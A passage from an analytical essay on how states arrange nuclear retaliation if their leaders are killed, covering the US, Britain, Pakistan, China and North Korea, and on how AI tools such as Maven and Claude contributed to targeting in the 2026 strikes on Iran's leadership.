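In September 1961, as worries about Soviet missiles grew, Strategic Air Command asked for a command rocket. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*, the first test was on 31 May 1962, and Strategic Air Command had three launch sites in Nebraska by July 1963. These early rockets were a stopgap, and the Air Force later put the equipment on a few of its Minuteman missiles, with two powerful radio transmitters in place of the warhead.

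The missile broadcast a recorded, coded message to bombers in flight and missile crews on the ground, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*. It flew almost straight up because its transmitters could reach only receivers within their line of sight. From 1,000 km up, a transmitter can reach receivers about 3,400 km away along the ground.

The president, or somebody acting with the president's authority, had to decide to retaliate before the rocket was launched. The War Zone's *America's Cold War Doomsday Satellite* describes the rocket as a backup for relaying the order when land-based and airborne links were unavailable. The crews who heard the order still had to check the codes and turn their keys. The rocket had no sensors to detect explosions and no way to detect a loss of contact with Washington, so it would have stayed in its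 silo if everyone with authority had died before giving an order.

Eisenhower's pre-delegation instructions allowed a general to give an order after the president's death, but he might have been unable to transmit it. Command rockets could transmit an order once someone had given it. Together, the instructions and the rockets did much of what Perimeter did, with a general in place of the sensors.

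### Britain

Britain has always been vulnerable to a decapitation strike because its government is concentrated in London, which a missile from a submarine in the Atlantic could reach in minutes. But since 1969 it has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea, so it can wait until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate. In letters of last resort, the prime minister instructs submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The options usually reported are to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command.

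The letter stays in a locked safe on board. The crew returns it unread when the prime minister's tenure or the patrol ends (accounts differ), and officials then destroy it. Feaver and Geers see the letters as a way to settle how much to reveal about pre-delegation. Everybody knows that the letters exist, but only the prime minister knows what they order, so an enemy cannot find out whether killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation.

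That uncertainty weakens deterrence somewhat. In the earlier model, a strike has a 60 per cent chance of silencing the leaders, and the backup works nine times in ten. If the letter is certain to order retaliation, the attacker faces a 94 per cent chance of it. If the attacker thinks the letter is equally likely to order retaliation or restraint, the figure falls to 67 per cent. A prime minister may accept weaker deterrence to keep the freedom to decide that killing millions of people after deterrence has failed would serve no purpose.

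Fear of decapitation explains the British letters better than it explains Eisenhower's instructions, because the letters apply only when the government is gone. The letters are also needed because a hidden submarine cannot rely on constant communication, so its commander must know what to do if messages stop. The commander can spend days finding out whether Britain has been destroyed, which makes mistaken retaliation much less likely than it would be for an officer expecting bombs on his own headquarters.

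### Pakistan

The evidence that Pakistan would pre-delegate comes mostly from the weapons it has built. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 km, meant to stop an Indian armoured attack. Crews would have to take it close to the front, where Indian forces could overrun them or jam their radios. If they had to wait for permission from Islamabad, they might lose the missiles before they could fire them.

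Pakistani officials reply that the National Command Authority, a committee of civilian and military leaders, keeps control of every nuclear weapon, including the short-range ones. No Pakistani order like Eisenhower's has been published, but the American instructions also stayed secret for decades, and Johnson's denial in 1964 shows how little an official denial proves. Pakistan's denial may also be true in peacetime but not in wartime, when Pakistan would move its missiles out of storage.

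Press gives a reason to expect such a change. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces. Its command system must therefore let leaders follow a battle for days, recognise when the enemy has crossed a red line, choose limited targets and still negotiate afterwards, not just order one final retaliation. Even mild damage to radars and radios could prevent this, so Pakistan might disperse its weapons or delegate authority well before its leaders were in danger of being killed. In Press's account, ordinary Indian air strikes could create this pressure even if India did not intend to attack the nuclear command system.

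Indian missiles could reach Islamabad within minutes, so the threat to Pakistan's leaders is real. But Pakistan's suspected delegation of launch authority would address a different danger, that the army might lose a ground war before it could use its short-range nuclear weapons. In that respect Pakistan is more like NATO in the 1950s than the Soviet Union.

### China

China is the hardest case for the argument. Its Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, kept launch authority to itself, and the military stored most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. The force was small enough to tempt an attacker. As late as 2019, it had about 290 warheads, and most of its missiles could not reach the American mainland, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026). For most of that time, China also had no effective early-warning system. If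 the argument were right, its leaders should have delegated launch authority.

Zhang's history suggests that Chinese leaders did not feel as threatened as outsiders expected. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and its leaders considered that force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the two countries were then close to being allies. China came to see the United States as its main adversary only after 2011. This is still consistent with part of the argument, because loosened control depends on fear as well as weakness. But it does not explain why Chinese leaders kept such tight control after the border clashes of 1969, when the Soviet Union had become their main threat.

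Since then China has expanded its force quickly. Zhang puts the arsenal at 620 warheads, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600. China has also built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles since 2020. The silos are easy to find in satellite photographs, so China must expect to lose many of them in a first strike unless it can launch the missiles before they are hit.

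The best evidence that China wants this ability comes from its warning system. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that the sensors and chain of command reveal more about the change in doctrine than the number of warheads does. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, which Korda (2026) analyses in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. An alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, and ground radars can probably confirm it. The Pentagon calls this an "early warning counterstrike" capability and compares it to launch on warning.

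These figures leave Chinese leaders little time. Blair says missiles can reach the United States in about 30 minutes from land or 15 from a nearby submarine. If they reach China as fast and the alert takes four minutes, about 26 or 11 minutes remain. In that time, officers must check the alert against radar data, find the leaders, obtain a decision and launch China's missiles.

The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles. Korda's team has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other sources. In December 2024 the Chinese military launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre. A force would need to practise this to fire before its silos were hit, but also to carry out any large retaliatory strike.

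This evidence concerns equipment, and most of it comes from China's main adversary. In a November 2025 white paper, China restated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning would arguably keep that promise, since the enemy would have fired first, but launching on a false warning would break it.

Zhang attributes China's build-up above all to fear that American strikes and missile defences would leave too few Chinese missiles to retaliate, so the build-up does not look like a response to decapitation either. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found a similar worry about the missiles. Launch on warning would also guard against decapitation, but it leaves the launch decision with the leaders.

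### Why some states delegated and others did not

| State | How exposed its leaders were | What it did | Does fear of decapitation explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Poor warning and communications in the 1950s; better later, but never secure | Gave up to seven commanders conditional authority, then withdrew it | Partly; air defence and the defence of Europe mattered too |
| Britain | Very exposed, with minutes of warning | Sealed letters for submarine commanders | Largely, together with the limits on contacting submarines |
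| Pakistan | Very exposed to Indian missiles | Says that control is central; may delegate in a war | Perhaps, but fear of losing a ground war explains more |
| China | Exposed, with little warning for decades | Kept control central; building the means to launch on warning | It did not delegate, and its newer measures mainly protect missiles |

Warning time does not explain well which of these states delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. China delegated none, although it had less warning than the United States had when Eisenhower delegated authority. The main threat to the United States was then still from bombers, which take hours to cross an ocean, but Eisenhower might not have heard about them or might have been unable to get an order out.

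Trust in the military better explains why some states delegate launch authority. Burr writes that Eisenhower had great confidence that his commanders would not overstep their instructions. He was a former general and knew the kind of men who would hold the authority. British prime ministers rely similarly on naval officers. In Pakistan the army dominates the nuclear programme, so delegation would mostly mean generals trusting other officers. The fear of a coup that might deter a civilian government would do little to stop them, though generals also have reason to fear mutiny and theft.

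China's leaders have shown much less trust in their officers. The Pentagon report describes how dozens of senior officers were removed in anti-corruption investigations, including some in the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that some of these removals had not been public before. Corruption had contributed to faulty equipment, such as malfunctioning silo lids. Leaders are unlikely to give launch authority to officers they suspect of corruption. But China's central control predates the purges by decades, so the purges cannot explain it.

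Submarines can wait months for an order, as Blair points out, so a government that has them need not rush its decision or delegate it to generals on land. But their crews may need to be physically able to fire without further help from home. Britain accepts this, and the United States did until the 1990s. China now faces the same problem, because a submarine on nuclear patrol has to carry its warheads rather than leave them in a depot on land. On 6 July 2026, China fired a missile from a submarine more than 7,200 km into the Pacific.

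The readiness of the force matters more than its size. China kept the tightest control even though its arsenal was small, which should have made its leaders more afraid of a first strike. It could do so partly because it kept most of its warheads in storage, so an officer with a launch order would have had nothing to launch. If China keeps armed missiles in its silos and submarines, that physical barrier will disappear, and its leaders will have to rely on codes, procedures and the obedience of their officers.

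## Has North Korea tied nuclear retaliation to attacks on its leader?

North Korea has stated publicly how it would respond to a decapitation strike, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Since September 2022, North Korean law has provided for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The constitution, as amended in March 2026, also allows Kim Jong Un to delegate the use of nuclear weapons. It does not require retaliation if he dies, although news outlets in several countries reported in May 2026 that it did. No public evidence shows that North Korea has a machine that could order a strike.

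### South Korea's threat to kill Kim

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it openly plans to attack Kim with conventional ones. Its Kill Chain plan, which dates from about 2012, calls for pre-emptive strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its senior leaders, if a nuclear attack looks imminent, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, is meant to punish the North's leadership for a nuclear attack. The two plans and missile defence make up what South Korea calls its three-axis system.

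The government of President Park Geun-hye told lawmakers about the punishment plan in September 2016, after North Korea's fifth nuclear test. Panda (2022), in *South Korea's "Decapitation" Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits*, quotes a military source who said at the time that Pyongyang would be "reduced to ashes and removed from the map". Another source described a special unit for finding and killing the leaders. The next president, Moon Jae-in, wanted talks with Kim and renamed the plan "Overwhelming Response". Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in May 2022, brought back the old name and put new emphasis on both plans.

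South Korean officials have usually presented the punishment plan as retaliation, but the source quoted in 2016 said the attack would come as soon as the North showed "any signs" of using a nuclear weapon. Kim therefore cannot assume that holding his fire will keep him safe. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) notes that American and South Korean forces have also simulated decapitation strikes in joint exercises. In 2017 the Trump administration denied that it was planning a limited "bloody nose" strike, but according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, it privately updated its war plans for killing the leadership.

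Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind these plans but rejects it. A dictator may be willing to lose soldiers, bases and factories in a limited war, so South Korea threatens his life, the one thing he is sure to value. And if only Kim can order a nuclear launch, killing him quickly might prevent one. But that gives Kim a strong reason to authorize someone else to order a launch.

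Panda mainly objects that North Korea's arsenal had grown too much for the plan to work. Between 2017 and 2020, the North began mass-producing missile launchers and warheads, and it later announced short-range nuclear weapons that could hit South Korean missile bases and command posts. South Korea might also fail to find Kim, as the United States failed to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. A failed attempt could turn a limited war into a nuclear one. A strike made for ordinary military reasons could do the same if Kim were in a bunker near the target and concluded that South Korea was trying to kill him.

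Panda also expected the threat to push Kim towards delegation, as Eisenhower had been pushed. He saw hints of this at a meeting of North Korea's Central Military Commission in June 2022, and thought Kim might limit the political risk by delegating authority only in a crisis. Panda wanted South Korea to use the same sensors and missiles against the North's launchers instead, and to convince Kim that a limited nuclear attack would gain him nothing.

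Supporters of the plans want to make them work better. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, published in July 2026 on 38 North, an American website that specialises in North Korea, calls for an upgraded three-axis system in which artificial intelligence helps to find mobile targets and shortens the time between spotting and hitting them. This would partly answer Panda's doubts about finding targets, but the paper's main example is missile launchers, which Panda also wanted South Korea to target. The paper does not address the risk that Kim might mistake a strike on a launcher or bunker for an attempt on his life, or the pressure on him to delegate. Its case rests on the imbalance between the two Koreas. It estimates that the North has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, while the South depends on American forces that might arrive too late.

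### The law of September 2022

North Korea's parliament passed its nuclear law on 8 September 2022, less than a month after Panda's article. Under the law, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport writes that this provision was new, but that the rule that only Kim could decide to use nuclear weapons already existed.

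The North Korean provision sets a much looser condition for a strike than Perimeter or Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command, which both required evidence of a nuclear attack. It requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". Nobody has to establish that Kim is dead or that the attack was nuclear. Read literally, the provision could cover any serious attack on the command system, including jamming or a cyber attack. The vagueness may help deterrence because an enemy cannot tell how far it can safely go, but it also leaves North Korean officers without a clear rule for when to hold fire.

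The provision names the command system, not Kim. The law lists attacks on the leadership separately, among the circumstances in which North Korea could use nuclear weapons. These also include a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" that the North judges to be "on the horizon", and the need to take the initiative in a war. So the law would let Kim fire first if he believed that South Korea was about to carry out Kill Chain. He would need the automatic strike only if he had waited too long or had not seen the attack coming.

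There is good evidence that the South Korean plans influenced the law. In his speech about it, Kim named Kill Chain and related strategies and said they justified his nuclear programme. But he had an obvious motive to blame Seoul, and parts of the law had other origins. According to Davenport, Kim had already set out the arsenal's two missions, deterring war and repelling an attack if deterrence failed, in a speech in April 2022, the month before Yoon took office. The automatic provision addresses a decapitation threat most directly, and it appeared four months after Yoon, who emphasised that threat, took office.

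### What the constitution changed

The old constitution made the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top government body and a post Kim holds, commander of all the armed forces. Article 89 of the new text keeps that wording and adds that the chairman commands the nuclear forces and may delegate authority to use them to the "state nuclear command organization". The 2022 law already mentioned this organization, whose members Kim appoints, but gave it the task of assisting him in deciding to use nuclear weapons and in carrying out that decision.

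Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) gives two versions of the new sentence. In its analysis, the chairman "should" delegate authority, but in its table comparing the old and new articles, he "may also delegate" it. The Korean text supports the table. In the brief *북한 新헌법의 의미* ("The Meaning of North Korea's New Constitution"), 차 and 한 (2026), two analysts at the Asan Institute in Seoul, quote the phrase as *위임할 수도 있다*, whose ending means "may" or "can also". An obligation would need a different verb form, such as *위임하여야 한다*. "Should" would turn an option into something close to a standing duty to share control.

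| | Nuclear law, September 2022 | Constitution, Article 89, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands the nuclear forces | Kim alone | Kim alone, unless he delegates |
| Role of the command organisation | Assists Kim | May receive authority to use the weapons |
| Condition | An attack endangers the command system | None stated |
| What follows | An automatic and immediate strike under an existing plan | Whatever Kim chooses to authorise |
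| Does Kim have to act at the time? | Apparently not | Yes, he must delegate before he dies or loses contact |

If a surprise attack killed Kim before he had delegated any authority, Article 89 would not help North Korea, and his officers would have to rely on the plan required by the 2022 law. The new clause is more useful in a crisis that Kim sees coming, when he could delegate authority as the danger rose and take it back if he survived. The clause does not bar him from delegating in peacetime, and North Korea has not announced whether he has done so.

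Analysts disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with its nuclear forces. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the clause very probably only makes existing wartime plans public, and that the 2022 law already provided for others to take over launch authority. But 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a close reading of that law, found no sign that it was meant to pass authority to a successor. The close reading is more convincing on this point, because a duty to carry out Kim's plan does not include authority to decide. So the constitution did add to the public texts, whatever secret orders already existed.

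### How automatic retaliation got into the headlines

In May 2026 several outlets reported that North Korea's constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy killed Kim. The News International's *North Korea 'will fire nuclear weapon' if Kim is killed* (2026) attributed this to a briefing by South Korea's National Intelligence Service. In *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, Aris (2026) also cited South Korean intelligence and wrote that an attempt to kill or capture Kim would automatically trigger retaliation.

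Evidence in The News International's article contradicts its claim. The article attributes the passage it quotes about a strike being launched "automatically and immediately" to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law. Except for small differences in translation, the passage matches the wording that state media published in September 2022. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen, as shown in Pyongyang Examiner's (2026) English translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, put the automatic strike in the headline but correctly reported in the article that Kim "can delegate" authority under Article 89.

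The South Korean unification ministry had given reporters a better account on 6 May, the day before the intelligence briefing. It provided a table of the old and new articles, which the Institute for the Study of War used for its comparison. The ministry drew attention to Kim's explicit command of the nuclear forces and the possibility of delegation. The intelligence briefing may have covered both the law and the constitution, since both bear on what would happen if Kim died. It is unclear whether the officials or the journalists conflated the two.

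North Korea settled the matter in November 2026 by posting the constitution on Naenara, its official web portal. Reddy (2026) writes in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that the official version confirmed the changes reported earlier. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, also describes delegation under Article 89 as something the chairman "can" do in *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026). The headlines were therefore wrong about the document and the date, but right that North Korean law provides for automatic retaliation, as it had for three and a half years.

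### A machine, a standing order or a signal?

North Korea has not explained what it means by "automatically". The word could describe a machine that detects an attack and triggers the launch, or a standing order that officers must carry out once they decide its conditions have been met. It could also refer to a prepared signal that Kim sends when he expects to die.

North Korea is least likely to rely on a machine to order retaliation. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions, but South Korea plans to attack with conventional missiles. Seismic or pressure sensors could not easily distinguish a conventional missile hitting Kim's bunker from one hitting an ammunition store half a mile away. The machine would have to rely on lost communications, which bombing or a power cut could also cause. It would be prone to false triggers in a conventional war, when South Korea would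 probably be bombing underground sites across the North.

There may also be a physical obstacle to retaliation. 38 North's study of the 2022 law suggests that Kim might keep warheads and missiles in separate places, under separate chains of command, until he orders troops to put them together. If he does, neither a machine nor a general with a standing order could retaliate after a surprise attack unless Kim had already readied his forces, because the missiles would have no warheads.

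The study finds that the law suggests people would be involved in the launch, because it gives the command organisation a part in the whole process. On the study's preferred reading, Kim would have prepared or recorded an order in advance, telling crews to fire particular missiles at particular targets. Surviving leaders would pass the order on and would not be expected to reconsider it. The strike would then be automatic only in the sense that the American "Furtherance" orders were.

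Panda also doubted that North Korea had a technical dead hand. He told reporters in 2022 that he expected organisational steps, in which, for example, a senior party official would authorise the release of nuclear weapons by confirming that Kim had been killed. This would require a judgment that the study's prepared order does not include. That judgment could prevent a mistaken launch, but the official would have to survive the attack and be able to find out what had happened.

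차 and 한 read the law and the constitution together as a mechanism that could automatically start a nuclear war if someone tried to kill Kim. They connect the two texts with the "nuclear trigger", a system North Korea introduced in 2023 to manage every step from Kim's order to the use of the weapons. But they describe the nuclear trigger as starting with an order from Kim, so it is evidence of faster control from the top and does not show that the system would work without him. Their reading is reasonable as an account of what North Korea wants its enemies to fear.

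The exact arrangement may matter less to an attacker than whether it would work. In the earlier model, even a backup that fails half the time raises the chance of retaliation from 40 to 70 per cent. So North Korea can benefit from an ambiguous law even if the plan behind it is crude.

### Why delegation is dangerous for Kim

Delegation carries the usual risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch, and it could also lead to Kim losing power. North Korea's political system rests on the idea that one leader makes every important decision, and the preamble of the new constitution requires the state to conduct all its affairs according to the leader's intentions. If Kim tells his officers that someone else could decide on nuclear war, he weakens that idea and gives the other person a reason to think about ruling without him.

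38 North's study compares five ways Kim could arrange for retaliation. It uses "delegation" more narrowly than the constitution does, to mean letting officers settle the details of a strike Kim has already ordered.

| Model | What happens if Kim can no longer command | Main danger for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order he prepared earlier | Enemies have a strong incentive to kill him before it goes out |
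| Devolution | A named successor takes over at a separate command post | The successor becomes a rival or prefers survival to retaliation |
| Delegation | Officers complete a strike he has already ordered | He may give the order too late, or too early out of fear |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may fire under stated conditions | They may misjudge the situation, and he has admitted that others can decide |
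| Hybrid | Elite short-range units have conditional authority, while long-range missiles wait for Kim | The same risks as pre-delegation, limited to a few units |

The hardest danger to remove is that a successor might not retaliate. Retaliation could not save Kim once he was dead, and it would probably get the new leader killed. South Korea or the United States might offer to spare a successor who held fire, and a successor thinking clearly might accept. An enemy that expected this would be less afraid to kill Kim. Kim could appoint someone loyal enough to retaliate anyway, but it is difficult to test whether that loyalty would outlast him.

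An order prepared in advance suits a personal dictatorship because the leader doesn't have to name an heir. The order could still fail, because it depends on officers to transmit it and crews to obey it, and they might also put their own survival first. Kim has replaced his senior commanders much more often than his father and grandfather did, which the study treats as a sign that he does not trust them.

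The form of delegation in Article 89 may be a compromise. Kim decides whether to delegate at all, and the authority goes to a body whose members he picks, not to commanders in the field. The article lets him share his most important power, while the rest of the amended text strengthens his position. According to *Quick Take*, the parliament can no longer remove him, and he can dismiss its president and the prime minister between sessions. However, the body that receives launch authority may be in Pyongyang with him during an attack. If its members are in the same bunker, one strike could kill both him and the people who are supposed to act for him.

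Kim's plans for using nuclear weapons may eventually force him to loosen control further. 38 North's study argues that a prepared order is useful only for a single massive retaliation, because nobody can adjust it as a war unfolds. Using short-range weapons on the battlefield requires commanders who can choose targets and timing. The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea has also been spreading its weapons across more mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy but may lose contact with Pyongyang. Pakistan faces the same difficulty. These pressures would exist even if nobody threatened Kim personally, so they weaken any claim that fear of decapitation alone produced the new clause.

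### Did the killing of Iran's leader cause the change?

North Korea's parliament adopted the amended constitution on 23 March 2026, about three weeks after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his advisers. Many people linked the two events because of their timing. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, told reporters that "Iran was the wake-up call" and that North Korean leaders "must now be terrified". But he also said automatic retaliation might already have been policy.

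In his speech to the parliament on the day it adopted the text, Kim accused the United States of "state terrorism and aggression", which Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) interprets as a reference to the war in the Middle East. 차 and 한 think the war strengthened his belief that keeping nuclear weapons is worth far more than anything he could get by giving them up. Neither the speech nor their argument connects Iran to the sentence on delegation.

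The Iran war cannot explain the automatic provision, which was already law in 2022. It might explain the delegation clause, but when that clause was added is uncertain. In September 2023, the parliament wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported. The ministry's table compares the new constitution with that version, but the parliament made further amendments in October 2024 and January 2025. According to *Quick Take*, the new text most likely combines changes made over several years, so the delegation clause could be older than the war.

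North Korea also did little to publicise the clause. Outsiders learned the wording from the South Korean government in May, and Naenara posted the official text only in November. If Kim had added the clause to warn enemies after the strikes that killed Iran's leadership, he had good reason to publish it at once. The Institute for the Study of War explains the clause by pointing to Kill Chain, the punishment plan and the dispersal of the North's weapons, all of which predate those strikes.

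The evidence shows at most that the Iran war may have led Kim to add, keep or stress a clause he already had reasons to want. The October 2024 and January 2025 versions of the constitution could show whether delegation came before the war. But *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the constitution had been offline since March 2024, so neither version appeared on the portal.

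## Could AI make strikes on leaders and command systems more effective?

AI already helps armed forces sort the intelligence they use to find leaders and command posts, and it has shortened the time they need to plan strikes. Nobody has shown that it could stop a nuclear state from retaliating. The best public evidence on AI's role in such strikes comes from the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026, but the attackers also had a human source and years of access to Iranian networks, and their target had stayed out of his bunker.

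### What AI could add

#### Finding leaders and mobile command posts

An intelligence service with satellite images, intercepted calls and camera footage usually has more material than its analysts can review. Software can combine these records and narrow down where a person or vehicle is likely to be. Israeli officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) that one such system searches data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and communications for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders. Tracking one person used to require confirming sightings by eye, but Israel has automated much of that work, according to The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprinted *Financial Times* investigation.

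Nobody has publicly demonstrated the same thing against a nuclear state's mobile command posts. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said he thought AI might make command posts on land easier to track and those in aircraft easier to target. For missile trucks, he said, it could cut the area that an attacker has to search and bomb, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Press had already listed AI in 2019 among the trends making it harder to hide, but he thought finding mobile forces remained a major challenge.

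*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the boldest projection, that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch another country's missile trucks, and presumably its command vehicles, almost continuously. This forecast depends on AI doing most of the engineering work in aerospace, and on rivals being unable to do the same.

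#### Mapping communications

Israel also used social network analysis, which treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. This can identify someone with a modest title who connects all the important people. The same method could reveal which relay station or staff officer the rest of a command system depends on. The Iranian government made this analysis easier by forcing the country's communications, including its own officials' messages, through central hubs so that it could shut down the internet. Nuclear networks are a harder target because states build them with several separate systems, some of which may not be digital.

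#### Planning strikes faster

AI's best-documented contribution is faster planning. In the war on Iran, the American military used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which merges data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications, then proposes targets, weapons and the units best placed to strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can also process damage assessments and produce a new target list within minutes. According to The Decoder, the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets.

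Planning strikes faster doesn't correct outdated intelligence. On the first day of the war, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still didn't show the building as a school, long after it had stopped being part of a military base. Officials blamed human error and thought AI was an unlikely cause. But an attacker looking for command posts would depend on the same kind of records, and faster planning leaves officers less time to notice an outdated one.

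#### Disrupting communications

Cyber attacks aided the strike on Khamenei's compound. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they had been "disrupting, degrading and blinding" Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Israel also interfered with about a dozen mobile phone towers so that callers trying to warn the guards would hear a busy signal. Neither account attributes any of this to AI.

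Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But he notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software flaws, which an attacker could use to delay the defender or make it doubt its sensors. Press explains that delay could be enough, because the attacker has more time to destroy the missiles if orders reach their crews late.

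### How much did AI contribute to killing Khamenei?

At about 9.40 am on 28 February 2026, missiles from Israeli jets hit the leadership compound in central Tehran. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, says that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would be there while senior officials met. The US and Israel had planned to attack at night and changed the time. An Associated Press source, quoted in Ynet's *CIA tracked Khamenei, Iranian leaders for months before US-Israeli strike, source says*, gave the same account of the tracking and timing.

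The documented use of AI came before the day of the strike. Israeli officials say their platform sorted the data they used to learn the leaders' habits, and that they had monitored the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the past year. On the day, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that the meeting was going ahead. The CIA also had a human source, whose information people familiar with the operation considered more concrete. Israeli doctrine also requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is present. These reports contain no claim that AI located Khamenei that morning or chose the moment to strike.

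The Israeli officials who praised the platform spoke anonymously and have an interest in making enemies feel watched. But independent experts find the basic claim credible. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at a Tel Aviv institute, says AI let Israel exploit "data that was always available but was previously impossible to process".

Much of the publicity about AI in this war concerned a different system, Anthropic's model Claude. Goreja (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Claude to analyse intelligence, identify possible targets and simulate combat. Defense One (2026) explains that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. But an American official told Axios that US strikes concentrated on missiles and launchers, while Israel also targeted the leaders. Maven can list targets by category, including senior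 commanders, so it may have helped with some of the leadership strikes. The Soufan Center (2026), a New York research group, notes that the US government has not disclosed exactly how it used Claude.

The public may never learn the full answer. An American strike in Iraq killed a student in 2024. The military later told Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, that it could not determine whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning.

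Even with this intelligence, the attackers missed some people. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who later succeeded him, survived partly because he had gone into the garden. Iran's top intelligence officer escaped. In early March Israel bombed a building in Qom where the clerics choosing the next leader were due to meet, but they had held the meeting online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

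### Did Iran retaliate on instructions given in advance?

Iranian forces probably acted partly on advance instructions. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions they already had (Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues, 2026, *Iran will pick a new supreme leader in 'one or two days'*, Associated Press). Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had expected to lose their leaders and had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. A deputy defence minister said that each commander had named successors three ranks down.

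Araghchi also had a reason to blame isolated officers. Iranian weapons had just hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, and he told the interviewer that this "was not our choice", according to The Week's *Has Iran’s elite force split up?* (2026). Reuters's sources describe the Guards' new leaders as involved in every major decision, which suggests that central direction survived. The most likely account is that local commanders had permission to fire and a general idea of what to hit, while surviving leaders in Tehran continued to set the strategy.

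AI did not cause this arrangement. The National (2026) dates the doctrine, called "mosaic defence", to the mid-2000s, after the American invasion of Iraq. According to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, the Guards reorganised around 2009 so that each of Iran's 31 provinces had its own headquarters and chain of command. For conventional forces, Iran's experience therefore supports the older argument that states respond to decapitation threats by spreading authority.

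Small Wars Journal (2026) credits dispersed command with sustaining Iran's attacks on several fronts after repeated strikes on its leadership. The United States had hit over 2,000 command-and-control targets, and Israel counted more than 250 senior officials killed after Khamenei. More militant subordinates often replaced those killed.

The drawbacks of delegation appeared within a week. Turkey, a NATO member, said it intercepted an Iranian missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack on an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. If the denials were honest, subordinates may have fired at countries that Tehran did not want to fight, or the weapons may have gone astray. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) describes the underlying danger as a military acting on authority given in advance, with nobody able to recall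 it. A single mistake of this kind with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic.

### Why Iran is an imperfect guide

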